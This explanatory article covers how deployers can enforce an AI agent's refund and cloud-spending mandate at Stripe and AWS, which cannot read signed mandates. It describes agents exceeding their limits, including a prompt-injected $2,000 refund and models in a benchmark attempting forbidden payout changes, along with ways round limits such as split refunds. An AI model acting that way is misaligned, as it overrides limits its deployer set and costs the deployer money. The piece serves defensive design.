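# Enforcing an AI Agent's Authority at Web Services That Cannot Verify Signatures

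## What it means that a service cannot verify an agent's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses each step of a task and carries it out by calling other software. It may search the web, answer a customer, issue a refund or rent a computer. Its deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for what it does. Deployers usually want to give an agent only some of their authority. Researchers and companies have proposed that deployers define this authority in a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may do, within what limits and until when.

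Most payment and cloud services cannot check a signed statement of an agent's authority. They check a key or token and, if it is valid, carry out the request. Such services are called legacy services, even when they are modern and well secured. Stripe, a payment company, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing, are both examples.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle customer support and manage its computing. The shop takes payments through Stripe and rents machines from AWS. The owner signs a mandate that lets the agent refund up to $200 per order and $1,000 a day, and rent machines for up to $500 a day. The agent then asks Stripe to refund $2,000 on a single order. The mandate forbids this, but the agent's Stripe key is valid, so Stripe issues the refund.

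### Keys, codes and signatures

An API key is a long secret string that a program sends with each request to a service's programming interface (its API). It is a bearer credential, meaning that it works for whoever holds it. According to Stripe's documentation page *Restricted API keys*, "any person, agent, or system" with an account's secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. For AI agents, Stripe recommends restricted keys, on which the account holder sets access to each kind of resource to None, Read or Write. A restricted key limits what its holder can do but, like a secret key, does not show who the holder is or what anyone told the holder to do with it.

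Many services instead use shared-secret authentication, which avoids sending the secret itself. The sender and receiver both hold a secret *k*. The sender feeds *k* and the message *m* into a function called HMAC (hash-based message authentication code) and sends *m* together with the resulting code, *t* = HMAC(*k*, *m*). The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the two codes. If they match, nobody altered the message on the way, and whoever made the code had *k*. The receiver knows that it did not write the message itself, so it can conclude that the sender did. An outsider cannot conclude this, because the receiver also has *k* and could have produced the same code.

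A digital signature removes that ambiguity. The signer keeps a private key, which is needed to produce the signature, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check the signature but not to create one.

Despite their names, AWS's Signature Version 4 (SigV4) and Stripe's signed webhooks do not use digital signatures. To authenticate a request under SigV4, the client puts it into a standard form, derives a signing key from its secret access key, and uses the signing key to compute a code with HMAC-SHA256. Each signing key works for one AWS service, in one region, on one day. AWS recomputes the code and processes the request only if the two codes match. In most cases, it also rejects requests that arrive more than five minutes after their time stamp.

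A webhook goes in the opposite direction, with Stripe sending a notice to the shop's server when something happens in an account. Stripe computes an HMAC over the notice's timestamp and body, using a secret that the shop can look up in its settings. The shop can therefore rely on a notice that a refund went through, but it can't use the HMAC to convince a court or an insurer, because it could have forged the notice with the same secret.

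AWS also offers SigV4a, a version that uses digital signatures, for requests that may go to more than one region. To verify these signatures, AWS needs only the customer's public key, which cannot sign requests, although the key pair is derived from a secret access key that AWS issued. A valid signature still shows only which key signed the request. An agent that can use the private key can therefore produce a valid signature for a request it is forbidden to make.

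A mandate puts the digital signature to a different use, because the deployer signs the limits and not the request.

| Credential | Who can produce it | What a successful check shows |
|---|---|---|
| API key or other bearer credential | Anyone with a copy | The sender had a copy |
| HMAC code (SigV4, Stripe's webhooks) | Either holder of the shared secret | One of the holders made it, and the message is intact |
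| Digital signature on a request (SigV4a) | The holder of the private key | That holder signed this request |
| Mandate | The holder of the deployer's private key | The deployer agreed to these limits |

Nothing in the last row concerns what the agent went on to do.

### An authorised agent and an authorised action

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how a service could check a mandate if it were willing to. The design extends OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give a calendar app access to an airline itinerary without sharing a password. The user logs in with an OpenID Provider, a company such as Google that confirms its users' identities to other websites, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to the user's and the agent's identity tokens and states the limits and expiry date.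 It may also include an address where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn it. A service that receives the token confirms that both identities are genuine and reads the limits before granting access.

South and colleagues distinguish authentication (who is this?), authorisation (what may they do?) and auditability (can everyone concerned confirm that the claims and credentials are unaltered?). Stripe's key check identifies an account, but it can restrict what the key's holder may do only as finely as the key's settings allow.

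South and colleagues argue that telling a model its limits in plain language is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. Plain language is ambiguous, and the model receives its limits as text, along with other text that may include instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection). They propose that a model translate the user's wishes into structured rules about particular resources, and that the user review those rules. Ordinary software would then enforce them, even when someone has tricked the model.

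*Position* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), the version presented at a machine-learning conference, states that third parties must be able to verify both who delegated the authority and its precise scope. In the earlier paper, they had already warned that when a third party has to enforce the rules, its reliability becomes "a critical point of failure". A legacy service is the extreme case because it never examines the token.

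Much work has followed, most of it for services that agree to take part. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists a checkout protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, a Visa protocol that authenticates agents to merchants, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets the recipient verify a signed mandate. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, applies OAuth 2.0 and related standards to agents without defining a new protocol.

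Another such draft, Yossif's *Problem Statement* (2026), separates the moment T0, when a human signs the limits, from the later moment T1, when the agent acts and the human is absent. Valid credentials at T1 show that the agent may act, but not that this action, with this amount and recipient, falls within what the human signed at T0. Yossif describes the result as a confused deputy, the security term for a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks it. The analysis is useful, but the draft proposes no mechanism and has no standing as a standard. It has one author, and no IETF working group has adopted it.

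Its explanation of why existing tools leave the gap open fits the shop well. An OAuth scope names a class of operations, so it cannot distinguish a $20 refund from a $2,000 one. An audit log comes too late to prevent an action, and the system that acted also wrote the log. Payment mandates cover amounts and payees but not actions such as data exports or configuration changes.

Yossif then lists what a solution would need:

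- It must bind the details of each action to the signed limits.
- Someone other than the agent must be able to reach a verdict, and every verifier must reach the same one.
- It must treat an action as unauthorised whenever it cannot confirm the contrary.
- Its evidence must convince an outsider who shares no secret with the system that acted, which rules out HMAC.
- It must not depend on one transport or data format.
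- It should send borderline cases back to the human without asking about every action.

Yossif wants the same action and the same mandate to give the same answer at any verifier. The shop's limit of $200 per order comes close to allowing this, provided the agent refunds each order only once, but the limit of $1,000 a day does not. A $150 refund at noon is within the mandate if the agent has refunded $600 that morning and outside it if the agent has refunded $900. The verifier therefore needs the running total, and two verifiers with different totals can disagree. *Provable Authority* deals with this by reserving capacity against both the single and the cumulative limit, in one indivisible step, before it issues a single-use credential, which means that one component has to keep the count for every action.

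### How the $2,000 refund goes through

Suppose a shop gives its agent an ordinary restricted key with Write permission on refunds. A customer who paid $2,400 for an order writes in with a complaint, and something in the message leads the model to refund $2,000.

1. The agent's software sends Stripe a refund request. It contains the identifier of the original charge, the amount in cents (200000) and the key.
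2. Stripe checks that the key is valid and may create refunds. It is and it may. If the shop has set an access policy, a feature that Stripe's *API keys* describes and that limits a key to certain network addresses, the request passes that too, because it comes from the shop's own server.
3. Stripe checks the charge. Under the rules in Stripe's *Create a refund*, a refund may not exceed whatever part of the charge nobody has refunded yet. That is $2,400, so $2,000 is acceptable.
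4. Stripe creates the refund and returns its record to the agent.

No step compares the refund of 2,000 with the mandate's limit of 200. The request has no field for a mandate. The agent's software could put the mandate, or a reference to it, in the free-form metadata, which takes up to 50 entries of 500 characters each. Stripe would store this with the refund, but it doesn't use metadata for decisions such as whether to authorise or decline a charge, unless the account holder uses it with Radar, Stripe's fraud tool.

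This outcome depends on the shop's settings. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that block a refund above a chosen amount or hold it until a reviewer approves it. If the shop tags the key as belonging to an agent, a default rule for refunds applies unless the shop changes or deletes it. A rule set at $200 would stop the $2,000 refund, but Stripe would still not have read the mandate. Someone at the shop would have entered the limit a second time, in Stripe's own format. If the owner later signed a new mandate with a $100 limit, the rule would stay at $200 until someone changed it.

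### Where a limit binds

An action takes effect when the service performs it, and the service performs any action that passes its own checks. If those checks do not include the mandate, the mandate can change the outcome only through an enforcement point, which is another component that reads the limit and can refuse the action. Stripe's refund check is not an enforcement point for the mandate, because it can refuse a refund but does not read the mandate. An auditor who reads the mandate is not one either if they review the log only after the actions have taken effect.

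An enforcement point has to keep working when the model fails, so the model cannot fill that role. It can read the mandate and decline to act, but the mandate is meant to restrain the model itself. If a customer's message has persuaded the model that a $2,000 refund is in order, both its reading of the mandate and its ability to refuse have failed.

The check must also cover every route to the service. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) applies to agents the old principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every protected operation. It notes that a single step by an agent may set off effects in several tools and outside services, and that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. A filter that inspects the shop's refund requests gives little protection if the agent can read the key from a file and call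 Stripe directly. The filter therefore has to control the key. A credential broker does this by holding the real credential and using it only for permitted requests.

A deployer can enforce the mandate at a legacy service in two ways. It can translate the mandate's limits into rules the service already enforces, although some limits can't be expressed that way. Or it can put an enforcement point in front of the service and keep the key away from the agent, but this adds another component that must be trusted.

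### Preventing, detecting, proving and recovering

A mandate can be useful even where it does not bind, because it records what the owner had permitted in a form that is hard to dispute later. Whether this record helps depends on what the owner wants, and discussions of agent security often conflate four different aims.

Preventing the refund means that the $2,000 never leaves. Only an enforcement point does this, and it must act before Stripe does.

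Detecting a forbidden refund means that the owner learns of it, preferably soon, because an agent that has issued one can issue fifty more by evening. Detection requires comparing what happened with what the mandate allowed, using a source for what happened that the agent cannot falsify.

Proof must convince someone who trusts neither the shop nor its software, so it requires evidence that the party presenting it could not have made up. The owner may be quite certain from the webhook and the Stripe dashboard that the refund happened, but an insurer does not have to accept those records. Proof must also establish both the agent's limit and its action, and the mandate establishes only the limit.

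Recovering the loss depends mostly on contracts, insurance and law. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a principal can be responsible for acts that a reasonable third party took to be authorised, even if the principal did not authorise them. They are uncertain how the doctrine will adapt to AI agents, and they offer verifiable delegation as a way to rely on it less. A legacy service cannot verify delegation, so the shop does not have that option there. A valid key used from the shop's own server looks very much like authority, so even perfect proof that the agent broke its mandate may not shift the loss from the shop to Stripe. South and colleagues also recount the case of Air Canada, which argued that it was not liable for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and lost. The shop probably has a better chance of recovering the money from the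 customer who received too much.

### The model, the host and the service

How much protection the shop needs also depends on whom it distrusts.

It may distrust the model, which can misread an order, follow an injected instruction or carry a task too far. This is the easiest case, because ordinary code outside the model can compare the amount with the limit. That code can even run on the same machine, as long as the model cannot change it or access the key.

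The shop may distrust the host, meaning the computer and software that run the agent, whether the shop or a hosting company owns them. The host passes on the requests, writes the logs and often stores the key. An intruder who controls it can skip a check that runs there and rewrite the log afterwards, so the check must run somewhere else, and the log must be kept somewhere else too. An approval rule at Stripe still applies when the host is compromised, provided the host has no login that can edit the rule. Outsiders may also distrust the host, because a log written by the shop's own server gives an insurer, for example, no more assurance than the shop's word.

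The shop may also distrust the service. Most deployers worry about this least, and a shop that worries only about its model can treat Stripe's records as true. But if those records contain a refund that the shop believes it never requested, the key cannot settle the dispute. Stripe can point out that somebody used the shop's key, and the shop can answer that Stripe receives that key with every request.

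## Payments and refunds through a Stripe API key

The shop's simplest protection against a bad refund is any restriction that Stripe itself enforces. Such a restriction needs no new component and works even if the model ignores every instruction.

### What Stripe checks

A request to create a charge or refund includes an API key, the payment details and, optionally, an idempotency key, which is a string that lets Stripe recognise a repeat of the same request.

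What a Stripe API key allows depends on its type. A publishable key, which a shop can safely put in a web page, cannot create charges. Stripe no longer recommends the unrestricted secret key for new uses. For restricted keys, Stripe's *API permissions reference* lists the requests that each permission allows, by method (such as POST, which creates or changes something) and address. Permission to create refunds therefore covers every refund on the account, regardless of amount or recipient.

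Stripe also checks the state of the payment. A refund must name an existing charge or its PaymentIntent, which is Stripe's record of an attempt to collect a payment. Stripe allows several partial refunds on one charge, up to its full amount. The amount field is optional, and a request without it refunds everything that remains, so an agent that omits it on a $2,400 order with no earlier refunds sends back the full $2,400.

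According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, a refund can go only to the payment method the customer originally used. A stranger who plants an instruction in a web page can therefore make the agent waste the shop's money but can't collect it. A dishonest customer can still profit by paying for goods, keeping them and persuading the agent to issue a refund. The shop then loses the price of the goods and the processing fee on the original payment, which Stripe does not return.

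The refund request may also state a reason, for which Stripe accepts three values: duplicate, fraudulent, or requested by the customer. The agent picks the reason, and Stripe cannot tell from the request whether it is true. The choice can do harm because "fraudulent" adds the customer's card and email address to the shop's block lists.

New charges are even less limited, because no earlier payment sets a maximum. The request specifies the amount, the currency and the card to charge. The customer's bank may decline the charge, but the bank doesn't know what the shop's owner allowed.

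### Approval rules

The amount is one part of the mandate that the shop can have Stripe check, using an approval rule. Stripe's *Everything we announced at Sessions 2026* (2026) lists a preview of approval flows for sensitive actions among its guardrails for agents. A rule can also set conditions on who attempts the action and how many requests are made in a given period.

When a rule holds a refund requested with an agent's key, the agent receives an `approval_required` error and Stripe sends the request to a reviewer. If the reviewer approves, Stripe completes the refund without further action by the agent. If nobody approves it within 14 days, the request expires. Stripe does not let people approve their own requests, but it treats an agent's key as a separate actor, so an owner who works alone can still review the agent's refunds. The agent can attach a justification, but the reviewer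 should read it with some suspicion, because any message that misled the agent may also have shaped its explanation.

The default rules for agents' keys cover refunds, payouts, outbound payments and transfers, currency conversions and cancelled subscriptions. They do not cover new payments, so a shop whose agent may charge customers has to add a rule for such payments itself. None of Stripe's example conditions specifies a particular customer or purpose.

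The amount condition, as Stripe describes it, also applies to one refund at a time. A rule that blocks refunds above $200 stops the $2,000 refund, but the agent could still return the whole $2,400 in twelve refunds of $200. The shop can add a condition that blocks any request after the fifth in a day. Together, the two conditions cap refunds at $1,000 a day, which is the mandate's daily limit. They match the mandate only roughly, because five refunds of $20 use up the day's requests, and five refunds of $200 can still all go to the same order.

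### Cards for an agent that buys things

Stripe offers finer limits for an agent that buys supplies than for one that issues refunds. The shop can give the agent a virtual card through Stripe's card-issuing service. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* shows how to restrict a card to certain kinds of merchant, such as airlines and hotels, and in another example limits a card to $100 per purchase and $1,000 a month. If the shop sets no spending limit, Stripe applies one of $500 a day. Stripe also limits each purchase to $10,000, and the shop cannot change that limit. Merchants can accept agents' payments through Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens, but a card also works at merchants that have made no provision for agents.

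Stripe adds up spending on a best-effort basis, with a delay of up to 30 seconds, so an agent that makes several purchases in quick succession may exceed a daily limit before Stripe updates the total. The prepaid balance behind the card is a more reliable limit, because Stripe declines any purchase that the balance can't cover. If a shop keeps $500 in that balance, its agent can spend only roughly $500 until somebody adds more.

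With real-time authorisation, Stripe contacts the shop's server each time the agent tries to pay, and the server has two seconds to approve or decline. The server can enforce the mandate by checking the purchase against it, even though Stripe never reads the mandate. If the server does not answer in time, Stripe follows the shop's timeout setting, so when that is set to approve, an attacker can get a forbidden purchase through just by slowing the server down. If the shop has not set up such a server, Stripe approves the purchase without this check.

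### The $2,000 refund under each limit

The mandate allows $200 of the $2,400 order. The table shows how much money can leave, including the permitted $200, if the misled agent keeps trying after a refusal.

| Limit at Stripe | The $2,000 request | Most that can leave on this order | Most that can leave on the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted key with Write on refunds | Goes through | $2,400 | Every charge not yet refunded |
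| Refunds only to the original payment method | Goes through | $2,400, to the customer who paid it | Every charge not yet refunded, each to its own payer |
| Available balance too low | Waits, if the customer paid by card | $2,400, but later | Every charge not yet refunded, but later |
| Rule that blocks refunds above $200 | Stripe rejects it | $2,400, in twelve refunds | Every charge not yet refunded, in pieces of up to $200 |
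| Same rule, also blocking after five requests a day | Stripe rejects it | $1,000 a day, so $2,400 by the third day | $1,000 a day |
| Rule that holds every refund by the agent | Waits for a reviewer | Whatever the reviewer approves | Whatever the reviewer approves |
| Card limits and real-time card authorisation | Goes through | $2,400 | Every charge not yet refunded |

A low available balance mostly delays card refunds instead of capping them. Stripe keeps a card refund pending until new sales or a top-up cover it, and in some regions may debit the shop's bank account to recover a negative balance. The delay can still help stop an unwanted refund, because a refund that stays pending too long fails, and the owner can cancel some card refunds from the Dashboard for a short time. Refunds to other payment methods fail immediately if the balance is too low.

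None of the automatic limits matches the mandate's limit of $200 per order. Stripe has the figure it would need to enforce that limit, because it tracks how much of each charge remains.

### The confused deputy

The shop might expect the software that connects the model to Stripe to check the amount. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three sets of tools for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's own Agent Toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic read fixed versions of the public code to see whether, before a call proposed by the model takes effect, ordinary code compares its actual values with a policy and refuses the call unless the policy allows them.

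By default, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit do not do this. All three have what Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating, which limits the tools the model can use. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool the model names and run it with the values the model supplies. Both let a developer add a step that asks a human, but neither requires it. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and relies on the permissions of the restricted key. Within those bounds, the public code passes on the amount, currency, customer and payment the model chooses, without checking the amount, customer or destination of each call.

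These defaults allow a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. In the refund example, the deputy is the agent's software, which holds the shop's key and is entitled to issue refunds. The customer is not entitled to issue them, but writes the message that leads the model to choose the charge and the amount. The software then uses the shop's authority to carry out the customer's choice. This can happen without anyone stealing the key, and checking that the amount is a whole number would not prevent it, because 2000 and 200000 are both whole numbers.

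To demonstrate the fault, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock merchant system with LangChain tools. The test used fixed text in place of a compromised model's output. The text contained a request to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change. A companion test with LlamaIndex showed the same fault. Mellafe Zuvic reports no such test of Stripe's toolkit, so the finding about that toolkit is based on reading its code.

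In a companion benchmark of 27 models, the 12 cheaper ones attempted the forbidden action in 60.3% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. Rates ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini. These were attempts in a sandbox, on test cases written by one author, so the rates don't show how often real shops lose money.

In the audit, Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools, or assume anything about what it may add. This matters for the shop because a $2,000 refund that passes unchecked through the toolkit can still trigger a $200 approval rule on Stripe's side. The shop is exposed if it relies on the toolkit's defaults and has no such rule.

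As a remedy, Mellafe Zuvic proposes ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and its tools and refuses any call that fails one of its checks. The tool must be on a list, restricted values such as the account must be on their own lists, the amount must be between zero and a ceiling, and an idempotency key must be present where the policy requires one. The lists and ceilings must come from a source that no model has influenced, even in advance. This is stricter than the proposal by South and colleagues, in which a model drafts the rules and the user reviews them. Under ScopeGate's rule, the shop would have to use the customer's login, not the model's reading of the conversation, to establish which orders belong to the customer.

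ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. It also refused all 29 forbidden calls from a model that attacked it for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. These tests were small and were run by the program's own author. An earlier prototype had let through an amount of NaN ("not a number"), because the check for whether NaN exceeds the ceiling always returns false. The published decision procedure keeps no running total, so twelve $200 refunds on one order would pass if the order was on the list and each call had an idempotency key.

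### When one approval pays twice

A shop can overpay a refund even without an attacker. Suppose the owner approves a refund of $150 on the $2,400 order, and the agent's request to Stripe times out. The agent can't tell whether the request never arrived or Stripe issued the refund and the reply got lost. If it retries and the first request had worked, the customer receives $300.

Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes using idempotency keys to handle a lost reply. The agent's software generates a unique string as the key and sends it with the request, and Stripe saves the result under that key. If the same key arrives again, Stripe returns the saved result and does not issue a second refund. If the repeated request has different details, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error, according to its *Idempotent requests*.

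Stripe can recognize a repeated refund request only if both attempts carry the same idempotency key, a string sent with the request. Stripe's software libraries can generate a key and reuse it when they retry automatically, but this protects only the retries within a single call. If the model calls the refund tool again after a timeout, the library treats that as a new call and may generate a new key, leaving Stripe no way to connect the two requests. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises developers to save one key per operation and send it with every attempt, even after the program restarts.

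In the API version that handles these refunds, Stripe guarantees to keep idempotency keys for only 24 hours, so a retry after that may count as a new request. If the outcome is still unknown after a day, the developer should stop retrying and look for the refund in Stripe's records. A server error also leaves the outcome unknown, because Stripe may have issued the refund before the error occurred.

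The shop can avoid much of this by deriving the string from the approval, so that every attempt under approval 7 uses the same string. If the model calls the tool again, it gets the earlier result, and if it changes the amount, it gets an error.

Without such care, the state of the payment gives only partial protection against repeated requests. Stripe rejects a second full refund because nothing is left to return, but a $150 refund could go through sixteen times on a $2,400 order, with each request under the mandate's $200 limit. *About Preventing Unintended Refunds*, from the website company Wix, describes a guard against this. The caller can include the total it expects the shop to have refunded already, and the server rejects the request if that total is wrong. No such check stops a repeated charge, so the customer pays twice.

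### A durable record of used approvals

Deriving the string from the approval requires a reliable record of approvals. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes CapLease, a system that keeps such a record. The paper starts from a weakness in single-use tokens, which many designs issue to an agent for one action. A service can refuse a token that the agent has already used, but if the agent asks again, the issuer may create a new token for the same approval. The approval then takes effect more often than it should, even though no token works twice. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

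CapLease defines an authorisation as α = (σ, e, b). σ identifies the action by who authorised it, the operation, all its details and the resource it affects. e is the event of the user confirming the action, and b is the number of times the action may happen. The database allows only one record for each pair of σ and e, so a repeated request maps to the existing record. For the $150 refund, with b = 1, the steps are as follows.

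1. The owner confirms the refund, and CapLease creates a record with the status "issued".
2. Before anything goes to Stripe, CapLease changes the status to "prepared" in one indivisible step. If two copies of the agent try at the same moment, only one succeeds. CapLease also computes an idempotency key, *k* = H(ν ‖ *j* ‖ tool), which is a hash of the record's identifier ν, the number *j* of this use and the name of the tool.
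3. The software sends the refund with *k*. When confirmation arrives, CapLease changes the status to "committed".
4. If the reply gets lost, the record stays at "prepared". The software sends the same request with the same *k*, and Stripe returns the earlier result.

The aim is N(effect) ≤ N(admitted) ≤ N(issued) ≤ *b*. This means the action takes effect no more often than CapLease lets it start, which is no more often than the owner approved. The database enforces the second and third inequalities, but the first also depends on the outside service recognising *k*.

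Xu and colleagues measured how often agents repeat themselves by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, with four kinds of uncertain outcome and three runs of each combination. In 4,036 of the 10,152 runs (39.8%), the agent proposed an equivalent action again. The rate was 58% when the confirmation was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% when another agent took over or the program restarted. Proposing an action again is often reasonable when the agent has heard nothing back, and it causes a double payment only if the rest of the system executes the repeat. A system that tracked only single-use tokens issued a new token for each repeated proposal.

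CapLease prevented all of these repeats from taking effect. So did a simpler design, the Server Ledger, which keeps the same records on a server but does not send the agent a signed description of its authorisation. The protection therefore comes from the records, not from a special form of token. Xu and colleagues also ran 12,000 tests in which they killed and restarted the software at different points. They found no duplicate effects as long as the outside service recognised the key, but duplicates occurred when the service ignored it.

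CapLease must also detect when two differently written requests are the same action. On a test set of such pairs, rules written for each tool cut the share it missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. Errors in the tool descriptions are more dangerous. When Xu and colleagues marked tools with real effects as read-only, 9,302 of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action.

At Stripe, the last step of CapLease's guarantee is certain to hold only for the first 24 hours, because Stripe may discard *k* after that. A shop that restarts an unfinished refund two days later must first check whether Stripe already has it. Putting the record's identifier in the refund's metadata makes the refund easier to find.

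The shop's mandate also differs from the approvals that CapLease tracks because it is a standing permission, with no confirmation for each refund, and it limits dollars, while *b* counts uses. The shop would have to decide what counts as one approval, perhaps one support case, and track the totals per order and per day separately. As with any enforcement point in front of Stripe, the shop would also have to keep the key away from the agent.

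## Renting machines on an AWS account

The shop's mandate also lets the agent rent up to $500 worth of machines a day from AWS. This limit is harder to enforce than the one on refunds because a request for machines, unlike a refund request, doesn't include a dollar amount. The agent sends the request to EC2, AWS's service for renting machines, and specifies the machine type, the number of machines and the software they should start with.

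Suppose the owner asks the agent to rebuild the shop's product search overnight. The agent decides that 20 machines with powerful graphics processors, at $30 an hour each, will finish soonest. AWS checks that the agent's key is valid and allows it to start such machines, and that the account's quota has room for them, then starts them. The agent has spent almost nothing at this point, but the cost grows by $600 an hour until somebody stops the machines. It passes $500 after 50 minutes, and the agent makes no request at that moment that anyone could refuse.

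A component in front of AWS could look up the price, but it could not determine how long the machines will run, because the request is the same whatever the duration. Running twenty machines for 40 minutes costs $400, which the mandate allows, but running them for a day costs $14,400.

### How late the cost data arrives

The shop could watch its spending and step in when the total nears $500. AWS Budgets, a tool for this, compares an account's costs with thresholds that the account holder sets. AWS updates the figures in Budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, but it commits only to updating the underlying billing data "at least once per day".

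When costs pass a threshold, Budgets sends an alert by email or to another program. The shop can also attach an automatic action, such as a policy that stops anyone in the account from creating more resources. That would prevent a twenty-first machine but leave the first 20 running. Budget Controls for AWS, an open-source tool that AWS presents as a safety net for new customers, is a stronger option because it can stop or delete resources at a threshold. Like anything that reacts to costs, though, it can't act until the cost data arrives.

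Google's cloud has the same problem. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, actual costs usually appear in billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer. A deployer can write a program that shuts services down when a budget notification arrives. However, *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, a thread on Google's developer forum, quotes Google's warning that this doesn't guarantee staying within the budget. Some usage may not yet be on the bill when the program acts.

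Cost data can also be wrong. *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges* (Dina, 2026) describes a pricing error in AWS's cost-reporting tool that produced estimates of up to $2.5 trillion. One user with $0.19 in charges received an estimate of $2.5 billion. An automatic action based on such an estimate would shut down a shop that had spent almost nothing.

### Calculating the overshoot

The delay makes it possible to estimate how far spending will run past a limit. Let *r* be the spending rate in dollars per hour. Let *d* be the billing delay, which is the time from the moment spending reaches the limit to the moment the cost data shows it. Let *s* be the stopping time, from then until the machines are off. The machines keep running for *d* + *s* hours after the limit, so

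overshoot ≈ *r* × (*d* + *s*).

The agent's 20 machines cost *r* = 20 × $30 = $600 an hour. If the data is 12 hours late and a program stops the machines as soon as it arrives, the shop spends $600 × 12 = $7,200 beyond its limit, and the whole bill is $7,700. The table shows how other delays change the overshoot.

| Case | *d* | *s* | Spending beyond the $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data 8 hours late, automatic stop | 8 hours | 0 | $4,800 |
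| Data 12 hours late, automatic stop | 12 hours | 0 | $7,200 |
| Data 24 hours late, automatic stop | 24 hours | 0 | $14,400 |
| Data 12 hours late, alert sent at 11 pm on Saturday, owner reads it at 9 am on Monday | 12 hours | 34 hours | $27,600 |

Twelve hours is a sensible figure for planning, but the delay can exceed it. The delay includes both the wait for the next update and the age of the data in that update. If updates come every 12 hours and spending crosses the limit at a random moment, the wait averages 6 hours. AWS warns that billing also lags behind the use of a machine but doesn't say by how long, so an update that arrives on time may still miss the last few hours of spending.

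The formula also assumes that *r* is constant. If the agent rents another 20 machines 6 hours into a 12-hour delay, the overshoot is 6 × $600 + 6 × $1,200 = $10,800. To get an upper bound, the shop has to set *r* to the highest rate the agent could reach. Purchases that AWS charges all at once, such as the upfront fee for reserving capacity, do not fit the formula, so the agent should not have permission to make them.

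Lowering the alert threshold can keep spending to $500 only if the agent can spend less than about $42 an hour. With a 12-hour delay, the shop would have to set the threshold at $500 − 12*r*, where *r* is the agent's hourly spending rate. At $600 an hour that is −$6,700, so even an alert on the first cent would come too late.

### Where a hard cap exists

Cloud companies have recently begun to offer caps that stop spending instead of just reporting it. According to Heaton's *A billing alert is not a spending limit* (2026), AWS announced one for its general services in September 2026. The account holder sets a monthly limit for a project, and when usage reaches it, AWS pauses the project and stops its resources. So far, only some customers have access. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published by the consultancy Convective on 4 December 2026, says that AWS offers no such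 cap, which is still true in practice for customers without access.

A monthly limit is a poor substitute for the shop's daily limit of $500. Thirty days at that rate come to $15,000, which 20 machines costing a total of $600 an hour would use up in 25 hours. AWS offers optional controls that act earlier, based on a forecast of when the project will reach its limit. One blocks new resources from launching about 7 days before then, and another shuts down the most expensive resources about 4 days before. Neither has time to work as intended if an agent spends the month's allowance in little more than a day.

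The spend limit can also harm the shop. When AWS shuts down an expensive EC2 machine early, it saves copies of the disks and then terminates the machine, which might be the one that runs the shop's website. If AWS pauses the whole project and the owner does nothing for 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. AWS designed spend limits for experiments and test systems, and recommends them for live systems only where a brief pause is acceptable.

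It is also unclear who pays for spending past the limit. AWS describes the limit as the ceiling on a project's costs before tax, and its instructions for restarting a paused project mention "usage that was not charged". This suggests that AWS may cover some of the excess, but the instructions include no guarantee that it will.

Google is clearer on this point but less generous, warning that its spend caps do not take effect instantly and that the customer pays for any excess. The caps, which Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes* date to July 2026, are still a preview feature. For some services, Google estimates costs from list prices so that it can act before the actual bill is ready. Heaton reports Google's claim that caps on AI services work within minutes. However, the caps cover only four services, two for AI models and two for running customers' code on demand. They do not pause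 machines and storage that are already running, so if the agent had rented its 20 machines from Google, they would keep costing money.

Caps work better where the provider can check the budget before doing the work. *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025) describes such a cap in Braket, AWS's quantum computing service. Braket can price a task on a quantum computer before running it, so it rejects any task that would exceed the remaining budget. The limit does not cover the ordinary machines that customers rent through Braket. For those, AWS refers customers to AWS Budgets.

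AWS's newest spending cap applies to calls to AI models. Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS unveils Bedrock Gateway to curb AI model spend*, reports that administrators can set a dollar limit for each user, group or role, and that the gateway stops requests once spending reaches that limit. The gateway is in restricted preview, and it could cap what the shop's agent spends on model calls but not what it spends on machines.

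### Limiting the rate instead of the total

The shop can avoid waiting for cost data by limiting what the agent can run at any one time. If everything the agent can run at once costs at most $20.83 an hour in total, it cannot spend more than $500 in 24 hours, even if nobody checks the bill.

Quotas and restrictions on machine types are the main tools for this. A quota caps how much of a resource an account may use, and AWS applies it when a request arrives. KodeKloud, a training company, says that quotas on AI model calls also act immediately, but that they limit requests per minute, not the monthly total. The shop can also write a permission that lists the machine types the agent may start. The table shows how each restriction affects the agent's 20 machines.

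| What the agent can run at once | Highest hourly rate | Most in a day | Spending during a 12-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 machines at $30 an hour | $600 | $14,400 | $7,200 |
| 4 machines at $30 an hour | $120 | $2,880 | $1,440 |
| 20 machines at $1 an hour | $20 | $480 | $240 |
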